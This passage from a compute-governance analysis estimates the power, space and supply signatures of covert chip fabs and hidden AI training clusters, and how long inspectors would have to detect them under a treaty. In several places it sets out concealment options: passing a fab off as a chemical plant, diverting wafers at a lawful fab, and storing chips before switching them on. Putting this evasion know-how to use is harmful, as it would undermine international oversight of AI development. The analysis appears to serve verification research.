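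The best way to estimate the fab's electricity use is to compare it with a real fab. The foundry GlobalFoundries (2021) says its Dresden fab uses 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 57 MW on average, and as much energy again for heating and cooling. Muldavin (2022), in *GF Foundry 101*, gives the Dresden fab's capacity as 850,000 wafers a year, so at full capacity it would use about 590 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer.

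*Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2023) lists 0.9 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre of silicon at 28nm and 1.2 at 14nm. A wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so these equal about 640 and 850 kilowatt-hours per wafer. They agree well with the Dresden figure, considering that the fab also makes older and simpler chips and may not run at full capacity.

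A fab producing 10,000 wafers a month would therefore draw only 8 to 12 MW. It could make the chips for the 700 MW cluster in three and a half months, using about 1% as much electricity as a six-month training run on that cluster.

| | Fab making 10,000 wafers a month | 10 MW cluster | 700 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average electricity use or capacity | 8 to 12 MW | 10 MW | 700 MW |
| Main floor space | 6,000 to 10,000 m² of cleanroom | 4,000 m² of computing halls | 290,000 m² of computing halls |
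| Staff | 500 or more | 25 | 400 |
| Regular deliveries | Wafers, gases and acids | Few | Few |
| Wafers needed for its chips | | 500 | 35,000 |

The cleanroom range comes from two GlobalFoundries sites. SemiMedia's *GlobalFoundries to invest €1.1 billion to double Dresden fab capacity* (2025) puts the Dresden cleanroom, the filtered space where the machines stand, at 60,000 square metres. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Chip giant GlobalFoundries to create 1,000 jobs in Singapore* gives a newer fab there 250,000 square feet (23,000 square metres) of cleanroom and a capacity of 450,000 wafers a year. A small fab would need more space per wafer than either, because it would need at least one of every kind of machine, and Muldavin counts more than 950 detailed steps in making a wafer.

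The cleanroom is also only part of the building. Bosch says its Dresden fab has a volume of 600,000 cubic metres, with metre-thick floor slabs and 66,500 cubic metres of concrete. Yet the fab uses only as much electricity as a town of 30,000 people, according to Silicon Saxony's *Why are semiconductor factories so expensive*. That would be around 7 MW, counting only household use. A search for large electrical loads could easily miss such a fab, though its construction site would be easy to notice.

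Other signs also reveal a working fab. Moeritz (2024) explains in *Was eine zusätzliche Chipfabrik für Sachsen bedeutet* that fabs operate much like chemical plants, with lorries bringing gases and corrosive liquids. Four chip companies produce 93% of Dresden's industrial wastewater, equal to the wastewater of 250,000 residents. A state could pass its fab off as a chemical or pharmaceutical plant, although the thick floors and specialised machines would be hard to explain during a visit. A covert data center can hide among a much larger number of lawful ones, and it needs almost no supplies once it is running.

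Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as limits on compute fall and covert fabs become feasible, the fabs will still be larger and easier to detect than the clusters they supply. The comparison supports this for a 10 MW cluster. A 700 MW cluster, however, would be easier to detect than the fab, because it draws at least 60 times as much power and has around 30 times the floor space.

Because so few wafers are needed, a state with a lawful fab making chips for cars might not need a secret one for a run the size of GPT-4's. It could process a few batches of AI chips and record them as experiments. The 500 wafers for a 10 MW cluster are about five hours' production at a fab the size of Dresden's, and according to Muldavin, GlobalFoundries sets aside more than 30,000 wafers a year for development work alone. Inspectors inside the fab could catch the diversion by checking the designs, since accelerators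 are unusually large chips, but a treaty that covered only the most advanced fabs would leave such a fab unmonitored. Diverting 35,000 wafers, 4% of Dresden's yearly capacity, would be much harder to pass off as research.

### Which signs come first

Building a fab takes years. GlobalFoundries had recently broken ground on the Singapore fab by July 2021, according to EE Power's *Dismissing Intel Takeover Rumors, GlobalFoundries Plans Significant Production Expansion*. It moved in the first machine in June 2022 and opened the fab in 2023. TSMC and three partners began building a fab in Dresden for 28nm to 12nm chips in August 2024, and it should reach full capacity by 2029, according to the European Commission. Muldavin allows 6 to 18 months between ordering a machine and having it ready for production. A state that had to buy its machines in secret would probably take longer. Koopmanschap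 and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, which could expose a fab before it produces anything.

The state can build the data center while the fab is still being equipped. Satellite images might show a new substation and rows of chillers, but the building would give off no unusual heat and have no steady load to measure until the chips arrived at the end of this process.

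Once they do, the load can grow by 200 MW a month, since a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month can supply 300,000 working chips in that time. If the state switches the chips on as they arrive, the site will pass 10 MW within two days. The state could instead store them and install them all at the end. The table compares these choices for a run the size of Grok 4's on central-estimate chips, allowing one month to install stored chips.

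| | 100-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1.3 GW | 360 MW |
| Time to make the chips | 6.5 months | 2 months |
| Time from first load to end of run, switching chips on as they arrive | 10 months | 14 months |
| Time from first load to end of run, storing chips first | 4 months | 13 months |

Four months is very little time to find the site, rule out innocent explanations and get inspectors inside. One HotSat-2 satellite couldn't search a country the size of Egypt in that time. Analysts could instead follow the power lines to a 1.3 GW site, but they would still need to convince governments to act.

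Stopping a run early also doesn't take away everything the state has gained, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. Suppose the state had stored its chips, and inspectors shut down the site 90 days after the first load appears. The 100-day run would be 60 days in and would have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 times GPT-4's total. The year-long run would have used only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a slower run draws less power but completes less training before an early shutdown. A partly trained model is usually somewhat worse than one whose developers planned to stop at that point, but it could still be valuable.

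The power use of a 10 MW cluster would give almost no warning of a large training run. If its chips matched the central estimate, the cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after 26 days, before most utilities had sent the site a second bill. Useful warning would have to come earlier, from signs of the fab that made the chips, its equipment or its staff. A state that used a lawful fab would avoid most of those signs.

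### How much the older node adds

If the state had diverted modern chips instead, it could have matched the computing capacity of the 10 MW cluster of central-estimate chips with about 1,300 H100s drawing 2 MW, and that of the 700 MW cluster with a 140 MW one. The older node multiplies the load by five, but this affects detection only if it pushes the site over a threshold.

With a threshold of 10 MW and a year to train, the choice between H100s and older chips affects whether a run stays hidden only if the run is between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Smaller runs stay hidden on either type of chip, and larger runs exceed the threshold on both. GPT-4's run falls inside this range, at 3 MW on H100s and 15 MW on the older chips. Runs at the two strictest treaty limits fall below it, and Grok 4's is well above it. If good concealment raised the threshold to 100 MW, the range would be 1.4 × 10²⁶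 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes Grok 4's run, at 71 MW on H100s and 360 MW on the older chips. With a very good 12nm or 14nm design, the load would be only double that of H100s, and the range would be much narrower.

Modern chips are easier to power, but records make them easier to trace. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC already has a record of every AI chip it has made. Inspectors could compare such a record with the chips they find in declared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that all but about a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far could be traced using public information. That still leaves many chips untraced, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s that US export rules restrict. Chips from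 a secret fab would not appear in any of these records.

For a small cluster, diverted chips are a better choice than building a fab, if the state can get them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,300 would cost around $40 million, while the Singapore fab was a US$4 billion project. A state has little reason to build a fab for a 10 MW cluster unless a treaty has nearly shut down the black market and inspectors are also watching its lawful fabs. A state that did build one would probably want a much larger cluster to justify the cost, which would make its power use large enough for outsiders to detect.
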